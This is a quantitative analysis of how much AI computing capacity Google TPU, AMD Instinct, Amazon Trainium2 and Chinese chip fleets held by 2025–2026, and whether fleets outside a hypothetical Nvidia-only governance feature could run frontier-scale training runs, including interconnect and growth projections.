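Epoch AI repeats this for every quarter since late 2022. Because every input is uncertain, it runs the calculation many times, drawing the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, and reports the median and the interval that contains 90% of the results. The medians in its quarterly table add up to 5.7 million TPUs, or 3.1 million H100e, by 2 November 2025. The 2.4 million v5e chips in that total supply only about 0.5 million H100e, while the 2.3 million v6e chips supply 2.1 million, so the chip count alone would be misleading.

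The table leaves out the last two months of 2025. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, a graphic that defines H100e the same way, gives 976,000 H100e of TPUs for the whole fourth quarter, which brings the total to about 3.8 million. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives almost 4 million for the end of 2025 (confidence interval 3.1 to 4.5 million). The graphic probably uses Epoch AI's data, so their agreement only confirms the arithmetic.

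Epoch AI also estimates that Google owned about 5 million H100e in all at that date, roughly a quarter of the world's total. TPUs made up about three-quarters of Google's compute, and Nvidia chips made up most of the rest.

About 16% of TPU capacity in early November 2025 was in the training line, the v5p and v7. The cheaper TPUs can also train models, but they have less memory, so a developer needs more of them to hold the same model.

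### Trainium

The Trainium estimate is based on one sentence in Amazon's earnings release of 5 February 2026, in which the company said that its second-generation chip, Trainium2, was fully subscribed "with 1.4 million chips landed". Executives said "over 1.4 million" on the earnings call.

"Landed" could mean delivered or running, and if it means running, the number delivered was higher. The statement also seems to describe early February rather than the end of December, which would make the year-end figure slightly lower. Because these possible errors work in opposite directions, Epoch AI uses 1.4 million for the end of 2025 and suggests an uncertainty of about 10%. A Trainium2 has about two-thirds of the H100's peak 8-bit speed, so the fleet equals about 0.94 million H100e.

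That figure excludes Amazon's older chips, Trainium1 and Inferentia. Estimates of how many of them Amazon deployed in 2024 run from 200,000 to about a million, but each is less than a third as fast as a Trainium2. Even a million of them would add only 0.19 million H100e.

Epoch AI's total also excludes Trainium3, which became generally available in December 2025. Morgan Stanley forecast that TSMC would make about 180,000 of these chips that year, but the forecast dates from February 2025 and counts chips at the packaging stage, well before delivery. Epoch AI judged this too little evidence for an estimate and accepted that its total might be too low.

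### Instinct

AMD sells Instinct chips to other companies, so Epoch AI can use its revenue to estimate how many it has sold. But AMD reports a single figure for data-centre revenue, which also includes its EPYC server processors, so Epoch AI has to assume what share came from Instinct.

AMD said that Instinct revenue exceeded $5 billion in 2024 and that quarterly revenue from its MI300 chips first passed $1 billion in the second quarter. Epoch AI uses these figures to estimate Instinct revenue in the other quarters, with Instinct's share of AMD's data-centre revenue rising from about 30% at the start of 2024 to 47% at the end.

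AMD has disclosed less about 2025. Epoch AI thinks the share fell to 25–40% in the second quarter, when US export controls blocked a chip AMD had designed for China and customers showed little interest in the new MI325X. It estimates that the share recovered to 40–53% in the third quarter, after AMD launched the MI350 series.

AMD's data-centre revenue was $4.34 billion in that third quarter, so the assumed share gives about $1.7 to $2.3 billion for Instinct. Analysts' price estimates range from $10,000–$15,000 for an MI300X to $25,000–$30,000 for an MI355X. Epoch AI's guess at the mix of chips sold gives an average price of about $18,000, which implies that AMD sold roughly 114,000 chips, or 203,000 H100e.

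The quarterly figures for AMD from January 2024 to September 2025 add up to 793,000 chips, or 1.0 million H100e. Voronoi's figure for the last quarter of 2025 is 226,000 H100e, which brings the total to about 1.24 million. AMD's fleet thus has more rated capacity than the Trainium2 fleet, with perhaps two-thirds as many chips, because an MI300X is rated at twice the speed of a Trainium2.

Some of this capacity will probably never train a commercial model. The El Capitan supercomputer, for example, uses about 44,500 MI300A chips, a version AMD designed more for scientific computing than for AI.

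### The fleets side by side

This table combines Epoch AI's quarterly data with Voronoi's figures for the fourth quarter of 2025 and Amazon's statement. The chip counts run to the latest date with a published figure, and the H100e column runs to the end of 2025.

| Fleet | Chips delivered | H100e, end of 2025 | 90% interval for H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google TPU | 5.7 million (to 2 November 2025) | 3.8 million | 3.1 to 4.5 million |
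| AMD Instinct | 0.79 million (to September 2025) | 1.24 million | 0.7 to 1.4 million (to September 2025) |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 1.4 million (to February 2026) | 0.94 million | none published; about ±10% |
| Huawei Ascend | 1.25 million (to December 2025) | 0.71 million | 0.6 to 0.9 million |
| Cambricon | 0.14 million (to December 2025) | 0.04 million | none published |
| Nvidia | 9.5 million (to 26 October 2025) | 13.6 million | none for the total; about ±15% to 20% a quarter |

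The low and high ends of the AMD and Huawei intervals are the sums of the low and high ends for shorter periods. This makes the intervals wider than true 90% intervals, since some of the errors should cancel. Epoch AI's data for AMD, Amazon and Huawei start in 2024, so the table leaves out anything those companies sold earlier.

The Huawei estimate relies on other analysts, who disagree widely. The research firm SemiAnalysis projected about 805,000 Ascend chips for 2025, while the US Commerce Department put the figure at 200,000. Epoch AI mostly follows SemiAnalysis because its work is more detailed, and suspects that the government counted only chips made entirely in China. Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, reports its unit sales, so its count is more reliable than most. Its main chip, the Siyuan 590, has only about a quarter of the rated performance of an H100.

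These figures count delivered chips, including those not yet running. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom record a sale on delivery to their immediate customer, which may be a server assembler, and that installation can then take weeks or months. Assuming a one-quarter lag between sale and operation, Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of the roughly 20 million H100e sold worldwide by the end of 2025 were running. About 2.8 million H100e of TPUs were running with the same lag, but a two-quarter lag reduces that to 2.0 million, barely half of what Google had bought.

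Epoch AI considers H100e most accurate for comparing chips used in training, which depends more on arithmetic speed than on memory speed. It is less suited to comparing how many users each fleet could serve.

### Two large revisions

In less than two months in early 2026, Epoch AI raised its estimate of TPU capacity by more than a third and cut its Trainium2 estimate by almost half. Its *Changelog* gives the reasons.

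The TPU revision on 29 January raised estimated total capacity by 36%, but the estimated number of chips by only 5% and Google's estimated spending by only 3%. Experts had told Epoch AI that Broadcom switches production between TPU versions faster than Epoch AI had assumed, so Epoch AI moved spending from older chips to newer ones. At Epoch AI's prices, $1 billion buys 73,000 H100e of v5e chips or 229,000 H100e of v6e chips, so moving the switch between them by one quarter greatly changes total capacity without changing total spending. Google doesn't publish the dates of these switches.

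Undoing the revision would lower the estimate for the end of 2025 from 3.8 million H100e to about 2.8 million, below the current 90% interval. The interval covers uncertainty in the model's inputs, but it accounts much less for a wrong assumption about how the production lines work. Epoch AI acknowledges that the mix of versions could differ substantially from its estimate.

The Trainium2 revision, on 23 March, lowered the estimate from about 2.5 million chips to 1.4 million. Before Amazon's statement, Epoch AI had started from two large Amazon campuses, where satellite images and company statements suggested about a million chips, and scaled that number up to allow for chips elsewhere. In its published version of this calculation, the two campuses hold 70% to 85% of the Trainium2 chips that Anthropic uses, and Anthropic uses 60% to 90% of all Trainium2 chips. That gives a total of 1.9 million,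 with an interval of 1.3 to 2.7 million.

Amazon's figure is close to the bottom of that interval, and it implies that the campuses hold about three-quarters of the whole fleet. In a note to the January table, Epoch AI was "relatively confident" that Amazon had shipped more than 2 million. Analysts with good information about the two largest sites still overestimated the total by nearly 80%, because they had to guess how many chips were elsewhere.

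Nvidia's shipment figures provide a test of the revenue method. Jensen Huang disclosed that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million Blackwell chips by October 2025, excluding China. Epoch AI's revenue model estimated 4.3 million and 2.54 million, about 8% too high for Hopper and 15% too low for Blackwell, even though it could draw on Nvidia's detailed quarterly reports. The TPU model uses the same approach with weaker inputs, and Google has never released a count to check it against.

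The TPU total could plausibly be off by 20% or 30%. That would not change the ranking of the fleets, since the bottom of the TPU interval is still more than twice either AMD's or Amazon's total.

### Nvidia's share of the world's capacity

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has "over 60%" of the world's AI computing capacity, so covering only Nvidia's products would leave out a substantial part of the market.

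The January table behind that statement works out to a 63% share for Nvidia, but it uses the old Trainium2 figure and ends before the close of 2025. Counting 1.4 million Trainium2 chips and the full fourth quarter, the share is 67%, or about 13.6 million of 20.3 million H100e. That is probably an upper bound, because Epoch AI leaves out smaller programmes such as Meta's. Meta has deployed hundreds of thousands of its own MTIA chips, though most are older models with a small fraction of an H100's speed. Epoch AI thinks the omitted designers together account for less than 10% of the world's capacity. If they made up the full 10%, Nvidia's share would be about 60%.

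In the first three quarters of 2025, again with the revised Trainium2 count, Nvidia received about 79% of the money spent on the chips in Epoch AI's data but supplied about 65% of the capacity. Google spent 7% of the money and got 20% of the capacity.

Most of the difference comes from prices. Nvidia earns a gross margin of around 75%. Epoch AI estimates that the B200 costs about $6,400 to make, while customers pay roughly $37,000 per chip, or about $14,600 per H100e, when they buy it as part of a larger system. Google pays about $4,400 per H100e for the TPU v6e. That price includes Broadcom's margin, but Google designed the chip itself and doesn't charge itself a profit. SemiAnalysis estimates that a Trainium2 costs Amazon about $4,000, or $5,900 per H100e.

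Part of the difference arises because Nvidia's revenue per chip includes some other server parts, while the TPU price covers only the chip and the module it sits on. But no plausible correction for those parts would close a gap of more than threefold.

A feature in all Nvidia chips would reach about two-thirds of the world's capacity, though a regulator that judged coverage by market share in dollars would expect almost 80%. The remaining third was about 6.7 million H100e at the end of 2025, and more than half of it was TPUs. Covering Google's chips too would have raised coverage to about 86%, and passing 90% would also have required covering AMD's or Amazon's.

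The two-thirds figure also assumes every Nvidia chip already sold has the feature. If only the chips Nvidia delivered from January 2025 onwards had it, coverage at the end of 2025 would have been about 44%.

### How fast the fleets are growing

Google's fleet grew fastest of the large ones in 2025. TPU deliveries rose from 0.73 million H100e in 2024 to about 2.8 million, a factor of 3.9. Nvidia's rose by a factor of 2.7, from 3.3 million to 8.9 million H100e, and Huawei's by a factor of 2.9, from a much smaller base. AMD's rose by a factor of only about 1.3 because its first half was poor.

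Amazon probably delivered about 300,000 Trainium2 chips in 2024 and 1.1 million in 2025. The split between the years is rough because it comes from SemiAnalysis's estimates of how many chips went through packaging.

Nvidia's share of new capacity was about 65% in both years. Google's share rose from 14% to 21%, mainly at the expense of AMD, whose share fell from 11% to 5%. Growth in the uncovered part of the market therefore came mostly from Google, which has the largest fleet there. The size of that fleet matters more here than the coverage figure.

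The only estimate of TPU deliveries for a specific 2026 quarter, from Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, is that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 in the third quarter, with a combined capacity of 2 million H100e. The capacity shipped was double that of the second quarter, but the number of chips rose by only about 65%, because Google was moving to more powerful versions. The average chip was rated at about 2.5 H100e, so nearly all of them must have been v7s or newer.

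TPU shipments in that quarter grew about 2.5 times from a year earlier, down from 4.4 times the year before. Epoch AI estimates that the total capacity of AI chips sold is also growing about 2.5 times a year, down from roughly 6 times in 2023. Google's share of new chips therefore seems to have stopped rising quickly, although one quarter is thin evidence. Epoch AI adds that overall growth may have slowed further, but this could reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had recorded no revenue from its new Rubin chips by the end of July.

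No figure for TPU deliveries in the first quarter of 2026 has been published. If they were about 1 million H100e, like the quarters on either side, total deliveries reached about 7.8 million H100e by the end of September 2026, roughly twice the total nine months earlier. If installation takes one quarter, about 5.8 million of that would have been running.

Estimates for newer chips depend more on the assumed price. Epoch AI's median price for the v7 is $12,000, close to the figures from one other analyst and from The Information, a technology news site. A semiconductor research firm puts it at $8,000, though its prices for the v5e, v5p and v6e closely match Epoch AI's. If the lower price is right, the same spending buys 50% more v7s. Broadcom also planned to start selling TPUs to outside customers such as Anthropic in 2026, so the total TPU fleet no longer exactly matches Google's own.

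The 2026 evidence for AMD consists of plans. NAND Research (2026) describes an agreement under which Meta will deploy 6 gigawatts of Instinct chips over several years, including a custom version of the MI450, part of AMD's next generation. An MI355X draws up to 1,400 watts, and Epoch AI estimates that a data centre uses about twice the power of its chips. On that basis, 6 gigawatts would support about 2.1 million MI355Xs, or 5.4 million H100e, more than four times all the Instinct chips AMD had sold by the end of 2025. The MI450 will presumably deliver more computing power per watt. The amount AMD has delivered so far under the agreement is unknown.

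The Chinese fleets remain small by comparison. Epoch AI's *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026. Cambricon is targeting 500,000 chips, most of them much slower than an H100.

There is no usable count of Trainium3 chips. Amazon said in February that customers were already running production workloads on the chip and that demand was strong, but gave no volume. A late-2026 estimate of the Trainium fleet that counts only the 1.4 million Trainium2 chips is therefore a minimum.

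## The fleets and the training runs compared

### How many chips each run needs

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts the H100's 8-bit peak at 1,979 × 10^12 FLOP per second. Its 16-bit peak is half that, about 0.99 × 10^15. At 30% utilisation for 90 days (7.78 million seconds), one H100e does

0.99 × 10^15 × 0.30 × 7.78 × 10^6 = 2.3 × 10^21 FLOP

so a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the size of Grok 4, needs about 217,000 H100e.

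The 30% utilisation and the 90-day run are assumptions, and both make the test harder for a fleet to pass. A common guess for utilisation is 40%, and the estimates for Grok 4 imply 56%. Astra's pre-training seems to have taken about six months. The last column of this table shows how far the requirement falls if the run lasts 8.6 months, which Epoch AI estimates is the longest that makes commercial sense.

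| Run size (FLOP) | What it stands for | H100e needed, 90 days | H100e needed, 8.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^26 | Grok 4; low estimate for late 2026 | 217,000 | 74,000 |
| 1 × 10^27 | threshold in the RAND forecasting question | 433,000 | 149,000 |
| 1.3 × 10^27 | central estimate for late 2026 | 563,000 | 194,000 |
| 5 × 10^27 | high estimate for late 2026 | 2,170,000 | 745,000 |

### How long each fleet would take

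This table uses the same assumptions to show how many days each run would occupy an entire fleet. Nobody could give a whole fleet to one run, because most of the chips are busy with other work, so the days only show how large a fleet's capacity is relative to the run. If a fleet needs 9 days, a tenth of it could do the run in 90.

| Fleet | H100e delivered | 5 × 10^26 | 1 × 10^27 | 1.3 × 10^27 | 5 × 10^27 |
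|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU, end of 2025 | 3.8 million | 5 | 10 | 13 | 51 |
| TPU, September 2026 | 7.8 million | 2 | 5 | 6 | 25 |
| Instinct, end of 2025 | 1.24 million | 16 | 31 | 41 | 157 |
| Trainium2, end of 2025 | 0.94 million | 21 | 41 | 54 | 207 |

The TPU fleet of late 2025 could do any of these runs within 90 days. The Instinct and Trainium2 fleets could do all but the largest in that time. The largest would take Instinct about five months and Trainium2 about seven, both shorter than the 8.6-month limit.

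The run sizes are estimates for late 2026, but three of the four fleet figures are a year older. Those three fleets have grown since then, so the comparison understates their size relative to the runs.

OpenAI and Nvidia say the Astra training run used just over 100,000 Grace Blackwell GPUs, each equal to about 2.5 H100e, for a total of roughly 250,000 H100e. That is 7% of the TPU fleet at the end of 2025, 20% of the Instinct fleet and 27% of the Trainium2 fleet. This comparison doesn't require a FLOP estimate, so it avoids uncertainty about utilisation, number format and run length on the OpenAI side. It doesn't show whether the chips in these fleets could work together as OpenAI's did.

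### Changing one assumption at a time

The next table gives the days each whole fleet, as of the end of 2025, would need for the central run (1.3 × 10^27 FLOP) and the high run (5 × 10^27 FLOP) when one assumption changes and the others stay the same. A figure above 90 means the fleet misses the deadline.

| Change | TPU, central | Instinct, central | Trainium2, central | TPU, high | Instinct, high | Trainium2, high |
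|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 41 | 54 | 51 | 157 | 207 |
| Utilisation 15% | 27 | 82 | 108 | 103 | 314 | 415 |
| Utilisation 40% | 10 | 31 | 40 | 38 | 118 | 156 |
| 8-bit arithmetic | 7 | 20 | 27 | 26 | 79 | 104 |
| Low end of fleet estimate | 16 | 72 | 60 | 63 | 278 | 230 |
| High end of fleet estimate | 11 | 36 | 49 | 43 | 139 | 189 |
| Only chips already running | 25 | 63 | 76 | 97 | 241 | 291 |

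For the 5 × 10^26 run, no change in the table takes any fleet past 41 days.

Utilisation matters most for Trainium2, whose fleet misses the 90-day deadline for the central run if it averages less than 18% of its 16-bit peak. The threshold is about 14% for Instinct and 4% for TPUs. An average of 15% is low but possible, for example if the team is new to the chip or much of the run is reinforcement learning. Google's long experience with TPUs makes an average near 4% very unlikely.

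Training in 8-bit arithmetic halves the time if utilisation stays at 30% of the higher peak. The Instinct fleet would then finish the high run in under 90 days, while the Trainium2 fleet would take two weeks longer than that. In practice the gain would probably be smaller, since memory and network speeds don't double with arithmetic speed. Chips whose 8-bit rating covers only integer arithmetic would gain nothing.

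Using the high or low end of the fleet estimates changes the results less than one might expect. Even without Epoch AI's January 2026 upward revision, the TPUs could finish the high run in 70 days. The Instinct interval stops at September 2025, but even with fourth-quarter sales added to its high end, the fleet would still need about 120 days for that run. Epoch AI lists a slightly lower 8-bit speed for Trainium2 than the one used for the 0.94 million figure, which adds about a day to the central run.

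Epoch AI doesn't subtract retired chips from these totals, but doing so would change them little. According to its quarterly table, TPUs sold before 2024 make up only about 5% of the fleet's capacity, because Google has bought so much more capacity since then.

Installation delays are more serious. The last row of the table assumes a lag of two quarters, the top of Epoch AI's range, for TPUs (2.0 million H100e running) and Instinct (0.8 million). For Trainium2 it uses the 670,000 H100e that Epoch AI estimates were online at Amazon's two largest campuses, which is a minimum. Every fleet could still complete the central run in time, but the high run would take the TPUs 97 days, just over the limit. By September 2026 about 5.8 million H100e of TPUs were probably running, enough to complete the high run in 34 days.

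A developer can also change the deadline. If the run has to finish in 30 days, the Instinct and Trainium2 fleets can complete only the 5 × 10^26 run, while the TPU fleet of late 2025 can still complete the central one. With 8.6 months, every fleet can complete every run. That 8.6-month limit is uncertain, and at 6.1 months, the bottom of Epoch AI's interval, the Trainium2 fleet falls just short of completing the high run.

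No single change reverses the answer for TPUs on the low or central run. Two changes reverse it on the high run, but they no longer do so once the fleet's growth in 2026 is counted. Instinct and Trainium2 pass the central run by factors of only about 2.2 and 1.7, and two moderate changes together can remove those margins. If utilisation is 20% and only running chips are counted, Instinct needs 94 days and Trainium2 needs 113, while the TPUs need 38.

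### Two other calculations

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) says in passing that a laboratory with 1 million H100e could do dozens of runs the size of GPT-4's at once. At 30% utilisation for 90 days, a million H100e would do 2.3 × 10^27 FLOP, enough for about 110 such runs. Epoch AI doesn't state its inputs, so its lower figure may reflect lower utilisation, a shorter run or caution.

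The choice of training run to compare against makes a larger difference. GPT-4, one of the best-documented models, dates from 2023 and used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. A run at the central estimate for late 2026 is about 60 times bigger, so the million H100e that could supply 110 GPT-4 runs could supply fewer than two of these.

The independent analyst who estimated 2026 runs from electricity capacity calculated that 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP in three months would take about 200,000 H100s, against 563,000 in the table above. Two assumptions explain nearly all of the difference. The analyst assumed 8-bit arithmetic, which halves the requirement to about 280,000, and 40% utilisation, which lowers it further to about 210,000. On the analyst's assumptions, the whole Trainium2 fleet could do the run in about 20 days. Reasonable assumptions about precision and utilisation can therefore change the estimate by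 a factor of nearly three for the same run, chips and deadline.

### How small an uncovered fleet would have to be

To make a 90-day run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP impossible without covered chips, a regulator would have to keep the fleet of each uncovered design below 217,000 H100e. That is about 1% of the roughly 20 million H100e that the world's chip designers had sold by the end of 2025. If one run could combine different designs, the limit would apply to all uncovered chips together, so coverage would have to reach about 99%.

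Google, AMD, Amazon and Huawei were all well above 1%. Huawei's Ascend fleet, at 0.71 million H100e, could in theory complete the run in about 28 days. Of the designers Epoch AI counts, only Cambricon was below 1%, and its chips would need well over a year.

Intel's Gaudi3 line was unsuccessful, but the 200,000 to 250,000 chips Intel aimed to sell in 2025 would have been about enough on their own for a training run the size of Grok 4. Each chip is roughly equal to an H100 on paper. Epoch AI calls the sales target relatively modest but doubts that Intel reached it.

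Nvidia's older chips are a bigger problem for a regulator than AMD's or Amazon's. If every AI chip sold from January 2025 onwards had the governance feature, the H100s and H200s that Nvidia had already sold would still lack it. Those add up to about 3.6 million H100e in Epoch AI's table, which is about 17 times the limit and almost as much as the whole TPU fleet a year later. Many companies own them, which makes it harder to assemble enough for a secret run, but several have more than 217,000 each. Epoch AI thinks AI chips typically last between three and six years.

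The 1% figure depends heavily on which training run the regulator wants to prevent. If a developer is willing to train for a full year, the limit for a 5 × 10^26 FLOP run falls to about 53,000 H100e, or 0.3% of the world's stock. For a 5 × 10^27 FLOP run in 90 days, the limit rises to about 11%. Instinct had about 6% of the stock and Trainium2 about 5%, so covering only Nvidia's and Google's chips, 86% of the total, would have left no single uncovered fleet big enough for that run.

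That is the best case for partial coverage, but it fails if AMD's customers train in 8-bit arithmetic at the same utilisation, or if they train for just over five months instead of three. A regulator could prevent 8-bit training only by controlling the software on chips that, by assumption, it doesn't control.

### When the runs might outgrow the fleets

If runs grow fivefold a year and a fleet threefold, the fleet's margin shrinks by a factor of 5/3 each year. A fleet that starts with M times the chips it needs runs out after

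t = ln M / ln(5/3)

years. Take the end of 2025 as the starting point and Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP as the largest run at that date. The TPU fleet then had 17.5 times the chips it needed for a 90-day run, Instinct 5.7 times and Trainium2 4.3 times. The TPUs would stop being enough in mid-2031, Instinct in mid-2029 and Trainium2 in late 2028.

The dates depend heavily on the assumed growth rates. Epoch AI's 90% interval for growth in training-run compute is four- to sixfold a year. It estimates that the world's computing capacity grows 3.3-fold a year, with an interval of 2.7 to 4.1.

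| Growth a year, runs and fleets | TPU | Instinct | Trainium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6-fold and 2.7-fold | mid-2029 | early 2028 | late 2027 |
| 5-fold and 3-fold | mid-2031 | mid-2029 | late 2028 |
| 4-fold and 3.3-fold | about 2040 | about 2035 | 2033 |
| 4-fold and 4.1-fold | never | never | never |

The starting point is uncertain too. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, and if runs had stayed on the fivefold trend, the largest at the end of that year would have been about 10^27 FLOP. Starting from that figure would bring every date in the 5-fold and 3-fold row forward by almost a year and a half. Evidence from 2026 doesn't settle the matter. By September the TPU fleet had about 14 times the chips needed for the central run, which would mean the margin had barely shrunk, but only 3.6 times the chips needed for the high run. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) says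 it has little data on the training compute of closed models released after early 2025.

Individual fleets also don't grow at the world's average rate. In 2025 Google's TPU fleet grew about fourfold, Amazon's Trainium2 fleet between four- and fivefold, and AMD's Instinct fleet only 2.3-fold. If AMD's fleet kept to that pace, training runs would overtake it in early 2028. Trainium2 will stop growing when Amazon moves production to Trainium3, so a projection for Amazon has to cover the whole Trainium line, for which there is no current count. Google's spending plans look consistent with the compute it buys each year continuing to grow roughly threefold. Constellation Research's *Google Cloud starts shipping TPU systems, becomes chipmaker* reports planned capital spending of $195 to $205 billion in 2026, about 2.2 times the 2025 figure, and Epoch AI notes that AI chips have become about 30%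 more cost-effective each year. But this is weak support, because capital spending also pays for buildings, power equipment and Nvidia chips.

A deeper problem with the projection is that the runs themselves need chips. Under the 5-fold and 3-fold assumptions, the first run too large for the TPU fleet, in 2031, would use about 4 × 10^30 FLOP and need 1.8 billion H100e, about 90 times everything sold worldwide by the end of 2025. Runs can grow faster than the chip supply only while their developers take a rising share of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's running AI chips at the end of 2025. If they kept growing a third faster than the industry, it calculates, they would reach about 80% within five years, after which their growth would have to slow to the industry's pace. Fleets and runs would then grow together, and any margin a fleet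 had left would stop shrinking. The crossovers that the table projects for the early 2030s and later therefore probably won't happen.

This kind of projection also assumes that the regulator cares about the largest run of the day. A regulator who wants to prevent a fixed level of capability faces the opposite trend. Epoch AI's central estimate is that training methods become three times as efficient each year, so matching a model that took 5 × 10^26 FLOP at the end of 2025 would take about 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP a year later, or 72,000 H100e for 90 days. If the world's stock triples over the same year, to about 60 million H100e, the largest fleet that the regulator could leave uncovered falls from about 1% of that stock to about 0.1%.

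## Whether the chips are close enough together to work as one machine

Comparing a training run with a whole fleet assumes that the fleet can work as one machine, but Google spreads its TPUs over many buildings in several states. If the links between two groups of chips are too slow, using both groups for the same run gains nothing.

### What the chips send one another

Developers spread each copy of a large model across hundreds or thousands of chips. These chips pass intermediate results to one another at every layer, because a chip can't start its part until it has the output of the part before. These exchanges happen hundreds of times per training step and only work over very fast, short links. Developers therefore keep all the chips that share a copy in one rack or, for TPUs, in one pod, a group of chips that Google joins with a dedicated fast network.

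The developer also uses data parallelism, which means running many copies of the model side by side, each on a different part of the batch. The copies exchange data only once per step, when they average their corrections to the weights at the end, but they have to send one number for every weight.

If the guess that Claude Mythos has 10 trillion weights is right, its training would require exchanging 160 terabits (trillion bits) per step at 16 bits per number. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* estimates the time between exchanges from the critical batch size, beyond which larger batches bring little benefit. It puts this size at about 1.1 billion tokens for a model trained on 2,000 trillion tokens and assumes that it grows with the square root of the training data. If Mythos was trained on about 120 trillion tokens, its critical batch size would be about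 270 million tokens. Training at that batch size would take about 445,000 steps, or one every 17 seconds over 90 days.

Epoch AI allows the exchange to take 5% as long as the computation, or about 0.9 seconds here. Sending 160 terabits in that time requires a connection of roughly 180 terabits per second. Over a 10-gigabit business internet line, each exchange would take almost four and a half hours. The inputs are guesses, but no plausible correction would make the ordinary internet fast enough for this method.

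Developers can consider putting different copies of the model in different places, but not splitting a single copy. A signal in optical fibre takes about 5 microseconds per kilometre, so it crosses 1,000 km in 5 milliseconds. That delay is trivial between copies, where it occurs once every 17 seconds. Chips that share one copy would incur it hundreds of times per step, adding seconds to each step.

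### How Google joins its TPUs

*Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood*, by Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues at Google (2026), gives the pod sizes for each generation of training TPU up to Ironwood, Google's name for the v7. The figures for the newest version, the TPU 8t, come from *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026). The last column again assumes 30% utilisation of the 16-bit peak.

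| TPU | Year | Chips in a pod | Pod capacity (H100e) | Pods needed for 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v4 | 2021 | 4,096 | 1,100 | 190 |
| v5p | 2023 | 8,960 | 4,200 | 52 |
| v7 (Ironwood) | 2025 | 9,216 | 21,500 | 10 |
| 8t | 2026 | 9,600 | about 30,000 | 7 |

Google gives the 8t's peak speed only for 4-bit arithmetic, so the table's 8-bit figure is assumed to be half that. The central run for late 2026 would take 26 Ironwood pods or 18 8t pods, so Google has to join several pods for a frontier run, even with its newest ones.

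The v5p shows the problem with number formats. Epoch AI rates it at 0.46 H100e, but Jouppi and colleagues list the same peak speed in 8-bit floating-point as in 16-bit, 459 × 10^12 FLOP per second. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit training gives a developer no extra speed on a v5p, whereas it doubles the speed of an Ironwood chip.

Each chip in one of these pods connects directly to six neighbours, in a three-dimensional grid that wraps around at the edges. Google builds the grid from cubes of 64 chips, each filling one rack. Copper cables connect the chips inside a cube, and 96 optical links connect the cube to optical circuit switches, which use tiny movable mirrors to steer light from one fibre to another. Google can therefore combine any cubes in the pod into one block within milliseconds and replace a faulty cube without moving a cable. An Ironwood pod has 144 cubes. Four jobs of 2,048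 chips use 128 of them, which leaves 16 as spares.

The switches also let Google use chips sooner after delivery. Google could not use a v3 pod until it had installed and tested all 1,024 chips. From the v4 onwards, it has used each rack as soon as that rack's 64 chips and cables were ready. Google's installation delays should therefore be towards the short end of the range.

A slower network joins the pods. Google's network for the TPU 8t, called Virgo, can link 134,000 chips and carry 47 petabits (thousand trillion bits) per second between one half of them and the other. That is at most about 700 gigabits per second for each chip, less than a tenth of what the chip can send inside its pod. A single slow machine can slow the whole cluster, so Google built Virgo to find and isolate such machines quickly (Siman-Tov and Singh, 2026, *Introducing Virgo Network, Google's scale-out AI data center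 fabric*). Another Google network, Jupiter, connects separate sites for the largest runs.

At 8-bit speeds, 134,000 of these chips equal about 430,000 H100e. They could do a run the size of Grok 4 in about 46 days and the central run in about four months. Google Cloud puts that group in a single data centre and claims that Google can also join more than a million TPUs at several sites into one training cluster, coordinated by its Pathways software. In *Our eighth generation TPUs*, Google promises "near-linear scaling" up to a million chips, meaning that doubling the chips almost doubles the speed. These are claims about a new product, published without results from a training run of that size.

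Large pods are convenient but not essential. Neither Trainium2 nor Instinct has anything like them, and OpenAI trained Astra on Nvidia racks that each connect only 72 GPUs at the highest speed. A fleet without large pods needs a better network between its smaller groups, and its engineers have to do more work to divide up the model.

Most of the TPUs in the end-of-2025 fleet were also outside the pods listed above, because they belonged to the cheaper line. The training line alone, about 500,000 H100e, would have been enough for a run the size of Grok 4 in 90 days, but slightly too small for the central run.

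### Gemini runs in several data centres

Google has trained its main models in more than one data centre since 2023. According to its technical report *Gemini* (2023), it trained Gemini Ultra, the largest model of that generation, on TPU v4 chips in multiple data centres. It kept each copy of the model within a pod and ran separate copies in different pods. Google found its network fast enough to keep all the copies training in step.

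Google used the same method for Gemini 2.5, training the models on multiple 8,960-chip pods of TPU v5p in multiple data centres (*Gemini 2.5*, 2025). Google didn't disclose the number of pods or the distance between the data centres, which Epoch AI describes as nearby buildings. These reports are good evidence that the method works, but they don't establish that Google has used it for a run the size of Grok 4, which would take 52 such pods over 90 days.

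Hardware failures slowed the Gemini 2.5 run somewhat, interrupting training several times an hour. Google's system continued with fewer chips after each failure, which lost tens of seconds, whereas waiting for replacement machines would have taken ten minutes or more. Training ran at about 97% of full speed while the failed group recovered. Overall, according to Jouppi and colleagues, the run achieved 93% goodput, the share of normal training progress left after subtracting failures and recovery. Gemini 1.0 reached 97% by a similar measure at a smaller scale.

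The 7% loss comes from failures, which would also happen at a single site, so the extra loss from splitting the run is unknown. Either way, 7% is small compared with the uncertainty about utilisation.

### How much capacity stands at one site

Epoch AI looks for large AI data centres in company announcements, news reports and other databases, then studies each one in satellite images. It estimates power by measuring the cooling equipment, since nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat. It then checks the result against permits and company statements, and uses it to estimate the number of chips. The power figures below are for IT equipment only. A whole site draws about 1.3 times as much, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the frontier data centers hub*.

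Epoch AI generally counts buildings less than 10 km apart as one site, whether or not a network connects them. A site's total is therefore an upper limit on the size of any one machine there.

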